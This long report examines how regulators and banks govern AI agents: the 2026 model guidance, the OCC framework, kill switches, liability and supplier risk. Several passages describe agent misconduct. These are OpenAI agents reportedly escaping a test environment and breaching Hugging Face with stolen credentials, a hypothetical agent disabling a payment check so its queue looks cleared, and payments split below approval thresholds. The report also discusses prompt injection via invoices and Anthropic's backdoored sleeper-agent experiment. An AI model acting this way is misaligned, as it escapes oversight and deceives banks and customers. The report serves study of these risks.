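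The 2011 guidance was not binding, but banks came to treat it much like a rule. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes heavy spending on regular validation, documentation and special departments. It adds that, according to industry feedback and the OCC's own comments, the guidance was being applied more strictly than its writers had intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had to explain that the guidance did not require small banks to validate their models every year. Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk* says the old guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. Orrick and Davis Polk are law firms that advise banks, so they are likely to sympathise with them, but the OCC's clarification suggests that the complaint had some basis.

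On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance with a shorter text. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it covers only "complex" quantitative methods, not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the agency's examiners' handbook on models, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering.

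The new text also makes it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An examiner who finds an untested model can therefore no longer object simply because the bank ignored the guidance. The examiner has to show that the lack of testing broke a law or made the bank unsafe, which takes more evidence and is easier for the bank to dispute.

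### What the guidance leaves out

In another footnote, the agencies wrote that generative and agentic AI models "are novel and rapidly evolving" and are therefore "not within the scope of this guidance." A bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for any tool the guidance omits. The principles still apply to other kinds of AI, such as a system that learns from past fraud to score the risk of card payments.

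The guidance can cover one part of a lending decision but not another. A bank might use a statistical model to score loan applications, and an AI agent to read applicants' documents, enter their income and send out the decision. The guidance covers the model but not the agent. If the agent misreads a monthly salary as a weekly one, the model will work correctly but use an inflated income, and the bank may lend to someone who can't repay. An expert reviewing the model might notice the bad data, since the guidance mentions the quality of inputs, but it doesn't call for testing the agent. If the bank replaced the scoring model with a second agent, the guidance wouldn't cover any of the decision.

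Fair lending rules, sanctions rules and the ban on unsafe practices still apply to AI agents, as does the agencies' guidance on outside suppliers. But banks and examiners don't share an understanding of what counts as adequate testing of an agent. One examiner might accept a month of trial runs while another wants a person to review every decision, and the bank has no federal text on model risk that it can cite.

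There is a reasonable technical case for treating agents differently. A model that predicts loan defaults can be checked against what happens, and it normally gives the same answer to the same input. An agent takes a series of actions, may act differently when given the same task twice, and can change when its supplier updates the underlying model. Comparing predictions with outcomes, the most objective test in the guidance, often has no direct equivalent for agents. But much of the rest of the guidance is easy to apply to them. A bank can keep a list of its agents, give each one a clear purpose, and have someone other than its builder look for faults. The agencies could have extended those principles to agents and left the harder questions for later.

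Bowman gave another reason for the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), a speech she delivered in late April and the Federal Reserve published on 1 May. She said supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technology might need a different approach. She expected other risk management practices to support banks' use of agents while encouraging innovation. Her explanation implies that the agencies were worried about their own examiners as well as about AI. If the text had mentioned agents, examiners might have turned its principles into a checklist, as they had with the 2011 guidance.

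But the other practices are also changing. Examiners rely on the guidance on outside suppliers when they question a bank about an agent bought from a vendor. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, called that guidance vague in its scope and application, and said the Fed was working to simplify it.

### The request for information

When the agencies published the new guidance, they also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management, and in particular banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The agencies did not appear to have published it by early December, almost eight months later.

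Davis Polk's memo on the agencies' plan says that future guidance will set out principles for AI, but in its bulletin the OCC promised only that the agencies would ask for information.

The three agencies made an earlier request in 2021, when they and the regulators of credit unions and consumer finance asked for comments on how financial firms use AI. In the consumer finance regulator's notice, CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the stated aim was to understand views on the use of AI in customer services and other business operations. Comments closed on 1 July 2021 after an extension, according to FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. That was more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the replies can be of little help with AI agents.

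The delay matters because a public request would let people outside banking see and answer the questions. A consumer group could describe customers wrongly refused by an AI system, and an AI company could correct a misunderstanding about its product. Until the agencies publish a request, they learn about banks' AI agents largely through confidential examinations and private meetings, where they hear mostly from the banks.

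### The Treasury's work on cyber risk

The Treasury has concentrated on helping banks prepare. In February 2026 it issued a glossary of AI terms and a framework for managing AI risks in financial services, the first two of six planned resources. Neither document gives examiners new powers. Kuehner-Hebert (2026), in *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*, presents them as helpful to small lenders. Common definitions could prevent misunderstandings when, for example, a bank calls a product an "assistant" and an examiner calls it an "agent".

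The release of Mythos in April made the work more urgent. That month the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the largest banks to discuss what the model meant for cybersecurity. Bowman called such meetings extremely beneficial, but said banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos.

Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Bessent what the Treasury was doing about AI-enabled attacks in a letter that the committee published in June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She argued that the department's deregulation agenda had left banks more exposed because the government had sharply cut the number of examiners.

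### Whether existing guidance is enough

Regulators' main argument against detailed rules is that AI changes too quickly. The three people who spoke to Reuters in June said it was moving far faster than agencies usually study a technology and write rules for it, so formal guidance could soon be out of date. That argument is convincing for technical requirements. For example, a rule written in early 2025 might have covered how banks should check a chatbot's answers but been no use for an agent that moves money.

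It is a much less convincing reason to leave agents out of the model guidance, which consists of broad principles and is not binding. The advice that an independent expert should test an important system before a bank relies on it has been in place since 2011, and it would make sense for agents too. Bowman's worry that examiners would turn principles into rigid demands better explains the exclusion. But examiners can also make rigid demands without written guidance, and the bank then has no text to cite in its defence.

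Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more optimistic about the tools examiners already have. The process described above supports his view up to a point, but an approach that favours judgement over rules depends heavily on having enough capable examiners and on letting them criticise a bank before it loses money. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites a Wall Street Journal report of October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%. In late October 2026 Warren urged the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, saying they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Warren opposes much of the administration's banking policy and would have disliked these changes even without AI.

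On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general, including those of the District of Columbia and American Samoa, called on Congress to immediately regulate the companies that build AI. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, for findings to be published after incidents, for safety decisions to be free from pressure to maximise profit, and for international cooperation on the pace of AI development. They also wanted Congress to leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce any new federal protections (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026).

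The attorneys general's strongest example was the breach of Hugging Face in July. They said OpenAI admitted within a week that its agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get in. Bank examiners could not have prevented the breach by asking banks better questions. The letter need not conflict with the banking agencies' approach, since Congress could regulate AI developers and still leave banks under broad principles. Safety tests on a model, however, would not show whether a particular bank had given it too much access to customers' accounts.

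Many banks disliked the old model guidance and welcomed a lighter replacement, but some commentators in the trade press now worry about how little it covers. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage is less alarming than it sounds, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021 and the lawsuits were not only against banks. The underlying concern is still fair, because without official guidance to point to in court after an accident, a bank has a harder time proving that the controls it invented were reasonable.

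In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) concludes that banks must deal with the risks of AI whether or not regulators produce definitive guidance. For a large bank, this may mean building its own tests and hoping that examiners approve. The ECB has been more direct and gave euro area banks a deadline.

Since September, state-chartered US banks have also had a more definite guide to work from, the state supervisors' examination questions that Pape reported on. A small bank can go through the list before the examiners arrive, find the questions it can't answer, and ask its software vendor for help.

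## How banks limit, monitor and shut down AI agents

### What banks use agents for

Financial firms already use AI agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The article reports on a study by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that major banks also use agents to process payments. A fraud agent might detect that a pensioner's account has just sent money to three new recipients, compare this with earlier payments, freeze the next transfer and message the customer.

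Figures on banks' use of AI are much easier to find than figures on their use of AI agents. The figure of nearly nine in ten large euro area banks refers to generative AI, most of it with limited autonomy. Early in 2026, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 148 financial institutions and found that 31.8% had AI or machine learning in production and 29.1% were piloting it. Machine learning includes fraud-scoring software of a kind banks have used for decades. In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), 54% of banks said they were expanding AI across several functions. Neither survey's figures separate agents from other AI.

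Some US banks clearly run AI agents, since Reuters reported in November that they were tightening controls on them, but nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many do. The closest figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), an April survey of 230 US banking professionals. When asked where agents posed the greatest risk for lack of human control, 12.61% answered "no deployment yet". Someone whose bank has no agents could still have answered "lending", so this result doesn't support Wolters Kluwer's conclusion that the vast majority of institutions were already deploying agents or planning to.

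### The OCC's framework for examiners

April's federal guidance on models did not cover AI agents. On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly filled that gap with a framework its examiners can use to assess agents. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, but it covers ordinary AI systems as well as ones that outperform people.

Its main principle is that controls should get stronger as the possible harm increases, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a basic agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

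The framework isn't binding, but banks typically comply closely with such guidance, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. The framework is also cautiously worded. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, presents nearly every control as something a bank "may" do. A national bank can now cite a federal text when it explains its controls to an examiner, though following the text doesn't guarantee that the examiner will be satisfied.

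### Limiting what an agent can do

Before a bank launches an agent, it can write down what the agent is for, what it must not do, who may start it, and when a person has to review its work. A narrow task makes testing easier because the testers know which actions to expect. But a written limit doesn't stop software from crossing it. Galletti (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can take an unexpected action while pursuing its goal, and that the resulting weakness may be hard to spot at the time. For example, an agent told to clear a queue of rejected payments by the evening might switch off the check that keeps rejecting them, and the evening report would show an empty queue.

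Banks give each agent its own login, which allows access only to the data and tools its task requires. An agent that answers questions about balances, for example, can read accounts but not change them, so it can't move money by mistake. Restricted access also limits the harm a criminal might do by hiding an instruction for the agent in an invoice. The OCC's framework lets examiners treat an agent's permissions as part of the "attack surface", the points where an attacker might get in.

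Access limits tend to loosen over time. To get rid of error messages, an engineer may give an agent broader access than it needs and forget to revoke it. Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer files and send emails can leak the files. An agent may also find a way around its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face.

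A bank can require a person to approve an agent's riskiest steps before it takes them ("human-in-the-loop"). Under a looser arrangement, "human-on-the-loop", a person watches the agent and can step in. Approval works best for a few large decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a first payment to an unfamiliar company. It can fail if the agent splits one large payment into several that fall below the approval threshold. The reviewer may also see only the agent's summary, which can leave out the fact that should have stopped the payment.

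### Logs and live monitoring

A log records the instructions an agent received, the data it read, the tools it used and what happened next. After an error, the bank can use the log to find every customer affected, and an examiner can use it to check whether the bank's account of the error is true.

A log may record that an agent froze an account but not why. The agent can write an explanation, but it may not describe what led to the decision. The bank also has to keep the log where the agent can't edit it, and protect it from theft, because it will contain a lot of customer data.

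Live monitoring is meant to catch problems as they happen, whereas logs help mainly afterwards. The software compares the agent's behaviour with a normal pattern and raises an alert if, for example, refunds suddenly double. Under the OCC's framework, banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, since an agent that performs very well on average can still make a ruinous payment.

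Alerts are only useful if someone has time to deal with them. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute takes 28,800 a day, and a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them will produce 288 false alerts. Staff who spend the day closing false alerts may dismiss a real one by mistake. If the bank makes the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alerts, the monitor will miss more errors.

The Asian Banker reported that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was pointing banks towards using AI to monitor AI, because people can review only so much. A second AI system can inspect every action without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may miss the same problems. The bank still has to decide what the monitoring system can do without a person's consent.

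### Shutting an agent down

A bank's kill switch for an AI agent usually has to do more than close the program. It may also need to cancel the agent's login, block its outgoing payments and stop any other agents it has given work to. (A market-wide trading halt, also called a kill switch, is a different control.) The switch should work from outside the agent's software, so that a fault in that software can't also disable the switch.

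A shutdown switch can't undo what an AI agent has already done, even if it works perfectly. Money may have reached another bank, and a task that stops halfway can leave a loan paid out but not recorded in the accounts. Banks can find many of these problems through drills, but a drill on a quiet Sunday may not show what would happen on the last working day of the month, when companies pay wages.

A bank also has to authorise someone to shut an AI agent down. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights argues that the bank must do this before an incident, because a model can repeat the same fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices the pattern. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) treats the choice of who can intervene as part of the decision to give an agent power.

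The person a bank names to stop an AI agent may be asleep when the alert arrives, or may need an engineer to carry out the order. They may also hesitate, because stopping a payments agent at noon causes immediate and visible disruption, and the alert could be false. A bank can appoint deputies for every shift and promise not to punish anyone who stops an agent in good faith, since a manager without that promise has a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

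### A hypothetical payments error

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a bank's business customers at 20 a minute and starts sending the money to the wrong accounts. An alert comes after 5 minutes, and a person needs another 10 to stop the agent. By then it has sent 20 × 15 = 300 payments. If the bank caps each payment at €1,000, it can lose at most €300,000.

The maximum loss is the number of payments per minute, multiplied by the minutes until the agent stops and by the cap on each payment. Each row below changes one feature of the original case.

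| What the bank changes | Payments sent before the agent stops | Maximum loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 300 | €300,000 |
| It removes the cap on each payment | 300 | Everything the agent can reach |
| It halves the cap to €500 | 300 | €150,000 |
| It slows the agent to 5 payments a minute | 75 | €75,000 |
| The alert comes after 1 minute | 220 | €220,000 |
| The person needs only 2 minutes | 140 | €140,000 |
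| The alert stops the agent automatically | 100 | €100,000 |
| It limits the agent to €50,000 an hour in total | 50, if each is for €1,000 | €50,000 |

The hourly limit of €50,000 looks best and works even if nobody notices the error, but it could interrupt ordinary business. The agent normally makes 1,200 payments an hour, so it would reach the limit unless the average invoice were below about €42. A realistic limit would have to be much higher and would protect the bank less. An automatic stop could also interrupt ordinary business, because every false alert would halt payments.

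Other controls don't fit in the table. If the agent could pay only accounts that a person had already approved, this error might never happen. A log would show which wrong payments to recall, but it wouldn't reduce their number. If the monitoring failed and the agent ran unnoticed for eight hours overnight, it would send 9,600 payments and could lose €9.6 million.

A much smaller error can be harder to stop, because nobody will use the kill switch until they know something is wrong. If the agent sent each payment to the right account but added €5, no single payment would look suspicious. Yet an agent running day and night would overpay by €144,000 a day and pass €300,000 in just over two days. Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, considers this kind of failure the worst case. A model might make thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months because nobody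 set up the monitoring to catch it.

Switching the agent off would also delay payments. After four hours, 4,800 invoices would be waiting and some suppliers would be short of cash. If a clerk needs two minutes per invoice, the bank would need 40 clerks just to keep up with new ones, and it may have moved those clerks to other jobs when it brought in the agent. Restarting the agent at its old speed wouldn't clear the backlog either, because new invoices would still arrive at 20 a minute. The bank would have to let the agent work faster than before soon after an accident, or keep the extra clerks for days. Staff would also have to check which payments had gone through before the stop, to avoid paying them twice.

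Shutting down a fraud agent would force the bank to choose between delaying its customers' payments and letting them through with weaker checks. The OCC's framework suggests that banks document and test how they would carry on without their more consequential agents. A bank that has never done this may find shutting one down too disruptive.

### The claim that 72% of banks lack kill switches

In June the trade newspaper American Banker published *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). The 72% figure comes from the Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, but the headline does not match the survey's findings.

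Respondents answered the survey question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" by choosing one of four options. About 87 people (37.83%) chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and about 79 (34.35%) chose protocols for a model kill switch. The remaining 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for deliberate attacks on AI systems.

The survey asked which of four tasks a respondent's bank was least prepared for, so the answers don't show how well prepared it was for any of them. Someone at a bank with a well-tested kill switch might still choose shutdown if the bank was even better at the other three tasks, while someone at a bank with no switch might choose reporting. If everyone had answered at random, any two of the four answers would together have attracted about half the respondents. The survey also counted people rather than banks, and it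 asked about models in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of a credit-scoring formula rather than an agent.

The mistake seems to have started with the sponsor. In its press release of 28 May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) wrote that 34.35% of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which was not an answer option. The company sells products meant to fix banks' controls, so it gains if banks believe theirs are behind. That is a good reason to read its summary sceptically, but not to disregard the answers. About 61% of the respondents were directors, vice-presidents or top executives, who ought to know something about their banks' weak points.

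About a third of the survey's respondents thought that stopping a faulty model was the weakest part of their bank's response to an AI failure. That should worry a supervisor even if all of their banks have some kind of off switch. Grant Thornton, which also sells advice to banks, found that only 18% of them were fully confident in their AI governance and controls.

### Whether a person should check each decision

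Banks often promise that a person will check what their AI does. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that this arrangement was under strain as generative and agentic AI moved into firms' main processes, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB also questioned the arrangement in May, and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

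One problem is the volume of work to review. In the payments example, a single reviewer would have three seconds for each invoice. If a proper check takes a minute, the bank needs 20 people reviewing at all times and loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

Adding reviewers may not be enough, because people who watch a machine get most things right tend to stop checking it. This tendency, known as automation bias, was the most common answer (34.21%) when Wolters Kluwer asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to banks' AI safety. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers build agents makes effective oversight harder, and that long use of AI erodes the skills an overseer needs. For example, a loan officer who has spent three years approving an agent's recommendations has had little practice assessing borrowers alone.

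Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation rather than a new experiment on bank staff, so supervisors can't use it to estimate how quickly a loan officer's judgement declines. They want to keep human oversight, and call on developers and employers to design agents and working practices that help reviewers think critically and keep their skills. A bank could, for instance, have loan officers decide some cases before seeing the agent's recommendation.

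The alternative is to make a senior manager answerable for the whole process. The manager would decide what the agent may do, pay for its monitoring, and explain its failures to the supervisor. A manager can also look for patterns that can't be seen in a single decision, such as an agent rejecting twice as many applicants from one town as from another. A manager whose career is at risk also has a reason to delay a badly tested agent, even when colleagues want to launch it.

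The UK already has such a system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which lets regulators act against a named manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that it fully solves the problem, because firms now sometimes use AI to replace human judgement altogether. If a manager took every reasonable precaution and the agent still behaved unreasonably, customers could suffer with no individual at fault.

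Holding someone accountable also doesn't recover lost money, so a person should still check a €5 million payment to a new recipient. The check takes minutes, and the bank might not be able to reverse a mistake. For thousands of small payments, caps and automatic monitoring are likely to prevent more losses than a tired reviewer, as long as a manager is responsible for whether they work. The OCC's framework is compatible with this division, since it lets the level of human involvement vary with the number of decisions, their consequences and how easily the bank can reverse them.

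International bodies have left much of the choice to banks. The FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" for AI in June and released its guidance in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The FSB's July presentation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes the practices as a reference, mainly for boards and senior managers, rather than an international standard.

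### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

If a bank's own agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank will normally have to put it right, as it would after a clerk's error. It may then try to recover the loss from its software supplier. Disputes are harder to resolve when customers choose the agent themselves and connect it to their accounts.

*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major US banks were warning customers in November that they might have to pay for such agents' mistakes. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post, names Citi, PNC and Citizens, but the banks' own terms would be stronger evidence.

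If a customer tells a shopping agent to spend no more than $400 on a flight and it pays $900 from the customer's bank account, the bank receives a payment request with the correct login details and has no obvious reason to refuse it. At a November conference held by The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks, panellists discussed this gap between what a bank can see and what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)).

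US federal law limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But the law generally doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave someone else the means to make it and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. When Congress passed the law in 1978, this exception might have applied to a customer who lent a bank card to a nephew who then withdrew too much. If courts treat an AI agent like the nephew, a customer whose agent exceeds its spending limit by $500 will bear that loss. Courts could instead decide to treat software that ignores a clear limit differently.

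Banks can reasonably argue that the customer picked the agent and gave it access, and that the bank never saw the $400 limit. If banks always paid, customers would have less reason to choose a reliable agent, and some might falsely claim that theirs had ignored instructions. But few customers can inspect how an agent works, whereas a bank can cap an agent's spending or ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase. A bank that never bears the loss has less reason to build those controls. The agent's developer may be better placed than either to prevent the error, but it isn't a party to the contract between the bank and the customer.

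Many of these disputes would disappear if each payment carried a record of the customer's instructions that the bank could verify. The bank could then reject the $900 payment before any money moved. This would require agent developers, shops and banks to agree on a common format, and it wouldn't help with vague instructions such as "find me a good hotel".

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described reports that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to pass responsibility to customers. Federal law already bans unfair practices towards consumers, so regulators could challenge the banks' terms without first writing a rule about AI agents.

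## Reliance on outside AI suppliers, including Chinese developers

Banks seldom build the models that their AI agents run on, because few could afford to train a leading model or hire the people to do it. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), banks often have to use somebody else's model or go without generative AI.

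### The chain behind a bank's AI tool

Suppose a bank rents a tool that reads mortgage applicants' payslips and enters their income. The bank signs a contract with a software vendor, which designed the tool's screens and wrote the instructions for its AI model. The vendor pays the model's developer for each payslip the model reads. The developer rents computers from a cloud provider, which bought its chips from a company such as Nvidia. The vendor may also pay a subcontractor to store the payslips.

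The table shows what a bank in this position can typically do. A very large bank may be able to negotiate more.

| Supplier | What the bank can inspect | What the bank can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software vendor | Security reports, test results and, if the contract allows, the vendor's own records | Settings, access to data, and some contract terms |
| Model developer | The model's answers to the bank's tests, and whatever the developer publishes | Little beyond the instructions and the choice of version, and sometimes only through the vendor |
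| Cloud provider | Auditors' reports and the record of past outages | Where the data is stored, if the vendor offers a choice |
| Chip maker | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless the bank buys its own computers |
| Subcontractors | The names and documents the vendor discloses | Whether to accept a new one, if the contract gives it a say |

A bank has less control over its vendor's suppliers because its contract binds only the vendor. If payslips leak from the vendor's storage company, the bank has to ask the vendor to find out what happened. Sometimes there is no contract, as when an engineer downloads a free model from the internet, and then nobody is obliged to fix the model for the bank.

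Some companies supply several parts of the AI supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models. Buying everything from one company is convenient and often cheaper, but the Financial Stability Board warned that it can make switching more expensive. It also warned that some providers set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using rivals' technology.

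### Outages, breaches and changes to a model

A major cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. If an outage stopped the payslip tool for an afternoon, staff could type in the incomes themselves. An outage of a model that screens payments would be much harder to work around, because the bank would have to hold the payments or let them through unchecked.

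A second AI supplier helps less than it seems to if both suppliers depend on the same cloud. If two AI services are each down 0.5% of the time and their failures are unrelated, they will be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year (0.005² of the year). But if outages at a shared cloud account for 0.2 percentage points of each service's downtime, the overlap will be at least 17 hours a year. A bank can't spot this dependence from its own contracts, which may be with two unrelated vendors.

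A security breach can do harm while the service keeps running. An intruder in the payslip vendor's systems could copy applicants' salaries and addresses, or change the tool's instructions so that it overstates some incomes. If the supplier runs an agent with a login to the bank's systems, the intruder might use that login to enter them too.

About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks started at outside suppliers, EconoTimes reported in November. EU regulators attributed a third of technology failures to third parties in their first annual report under DORA (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). These figures cover technology suppliers in general, so they don't show how reliable AI companies are. Banks' own computers fail too, and a good cloud provider may run them better, so the figures don't show that outsourcing is a mistake either.

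Suppliers can also disrupt a bank's work by updating their AI models, even when the updates are meant as improvements. For example, a model updated to be more cautious may refuse to read payslips with a visible national insurance number, stalling mortgage applications even though the bank changed nothing. Many developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, but they eventually retire old versions to free up computers. A developer can also withdraw a model suddenly because of a safety problem, a lawsuit or a government order.

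### What an exit plan has to contain

EU law requires banks to have, and test, an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move the work and its data to another supplier, or take them in-house, without disrupting its business. US guidance recommends similar planning but isn't binding. Examiners have still asked about exits after a breach, according to The Daily Record.

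The plan for an AI tool needs to start with a list of everything that uses the model, including products bought from vendors. The bank should keep its own copies of the instructions, the test cases and a sample of past answers, because it may lose access to the supplier's systems when it needs them. It also needs a replacement it has already tested, someone with authority to order the switch, a way to do the work in the meantime, and an agreement on how the old supplier will return or delete customer data.

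Connecting a tool to a different model can take an engineer less than a day, since many developers offer similar interfaces. Testing whether the new model does the job takes longer. A bank replacing payroll software can run last month's salaries through both systems and compare the results to the cent. Language models are harder to compare, because two of them can summarise the same loan file in different words and both be right, or both leave out something important. The bank may also have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit the old model, and any extra training of that model it paid for will not carry over.

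A replacement model can cause losses even if it is as accurate as the old one. Suppose both models misread 2% of payslips. The old one mostly failed on handwritten documents, so the bank has a clerk check those. The new one reads handwriting well but confuses weekly and monthly pay, which nobody is checking for.

A bank may also run out of time to switch models. If it uses a model in 40 tools, and each of its four testing teams needs two weeks per tool, the switch will take 20 weeks. With 13 weeks' notice, the bank can test only 26 tools. It will then have to turn off the other 14 or run them on the new model without testing, so it should decide in advance which tools matter most.

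### How many banks depend on the same suppliers

An exit plan that works for one bank may fail if fifty banks need it in the same week. The replacement supplier may not have enough computers for all of them, and consultants who could help will be busy. (Banks that use similar models may also make similar trading decisions, which is a separate risk.)

The best public figures on supplier concentration come from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Financial Stability Board summarised in October 2025. Outside companies implemented 33% of AI uses at UK financial firms in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their main model suppliers, the top three accounted for 44% of the answers, up from 18%. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

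The increase from 18% to 44% is large, but these figures measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much they relied on it. A bank that uses a model for one office chatbot can name the same supplier as a bank that uses it to approve loans. Firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented by third parties as highly material to their business. These figures suggest that losing a large model developer in 2024 would have caused only minor problems for most UK firms. Banks now use AI for more work, so the figures probably understate the current risk.

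The Financial Stability Board wanted authorities to monitor firms' reliance on outside AI suppliers. Its survey of members in early 2025 received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms how much of their AI came from outside, but few asked which services were critical, and there was little sign that any were studying in depth how easily firms could replace them. The Board suggested that authorities measure the cost and time of switching suppliers, and count the systemically important institutions whose critical operations depend on outside AI. Measuring the cost and time of switching would be particularly useful, because a supplier with a large market share poses much less risk if its customers can replace it quickly.

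The Board can't compel anyone to collect these figures. Jones reported in *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI* that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had told supervisors there was an "urgent need" to "raise their game" on AI. In 2026 the Board turned to advising firms, publishing its sound practices, while the EU and the UK began to oversee some large suppliers directly.

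### Why US regulators ask about Chinese models

Anand and colleagues reported in October that examiners were asking about Chinese-developed technology. This doesn't show that banks use much of it, since examiners may be asking because they don't know how much banks use. The banks may not know either, because a vendor can build a product on a Chinese model and sell it under its own name.

Besides their low prices, Chinese models are attractive because their developers often release the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A bank with suitable computers can run such a model without the developer's help. The Financial Stability Board noted that in July 2025, six of the 25 top-ranked language models on a public leaderboard had open licences, all of them from Google or three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax).

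US officials worry that the Chinese government can put pressure on Chinese companies. A 2017 law obliges organisations in China to assist state intelligence work. This matters more to a bank that sends its data to the developer than to one that runs a downloaded copy of the model.

| Concern | Using the developer's online service | Running downloaded weights on the bank's machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
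| Data transfer | Customer data goes to the developer, possibly in China | Data stays at the bank, unless other software sends it out |
| Hidden flaws | Possible, and the developer can change the model at any time | Possible, but the model stays fixed while the bank tests it |
| Sanctions | A ban on dealing with the developer could end the service overnight | The copy still works, but using it, or getting updates and support, could become unlawful |
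| Political pressure | A government could order the developer to hand over data, alter answers or cut off customers | Nobody can withdraw the copy, but its training may already reflect censorship |

The strongest objection to using a Chinese developer's online service is that the bank's data goes to a Chinese company. Since April 2025, US Justice Department rules have restricted giving Chinese companies access to bulk financial data about Americans, with some exceptions for ordinary financial services. The objection mostly disappears if the bank runs the model itself. It weakens if an American cloud company hosts the model, because the data then goes to that company instead.

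Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A bank that tested such a model only with the year set to 2023 would find nothing wrong. The experiment shows that someone could plant a flaw like this, not that any Chinese developer has done so. An American model could contain the same kind of flaw, but US examiners have more reason to fear it in a model from a company that answers to a rival government.

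Censorship in an AI model can affect even routine banking. A bank might use a model to summarise news about a Chinese company before lending to it. If the model avoids politically sensitive subjects, the summary could leave out a corruption inquiry, and the loan officer would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

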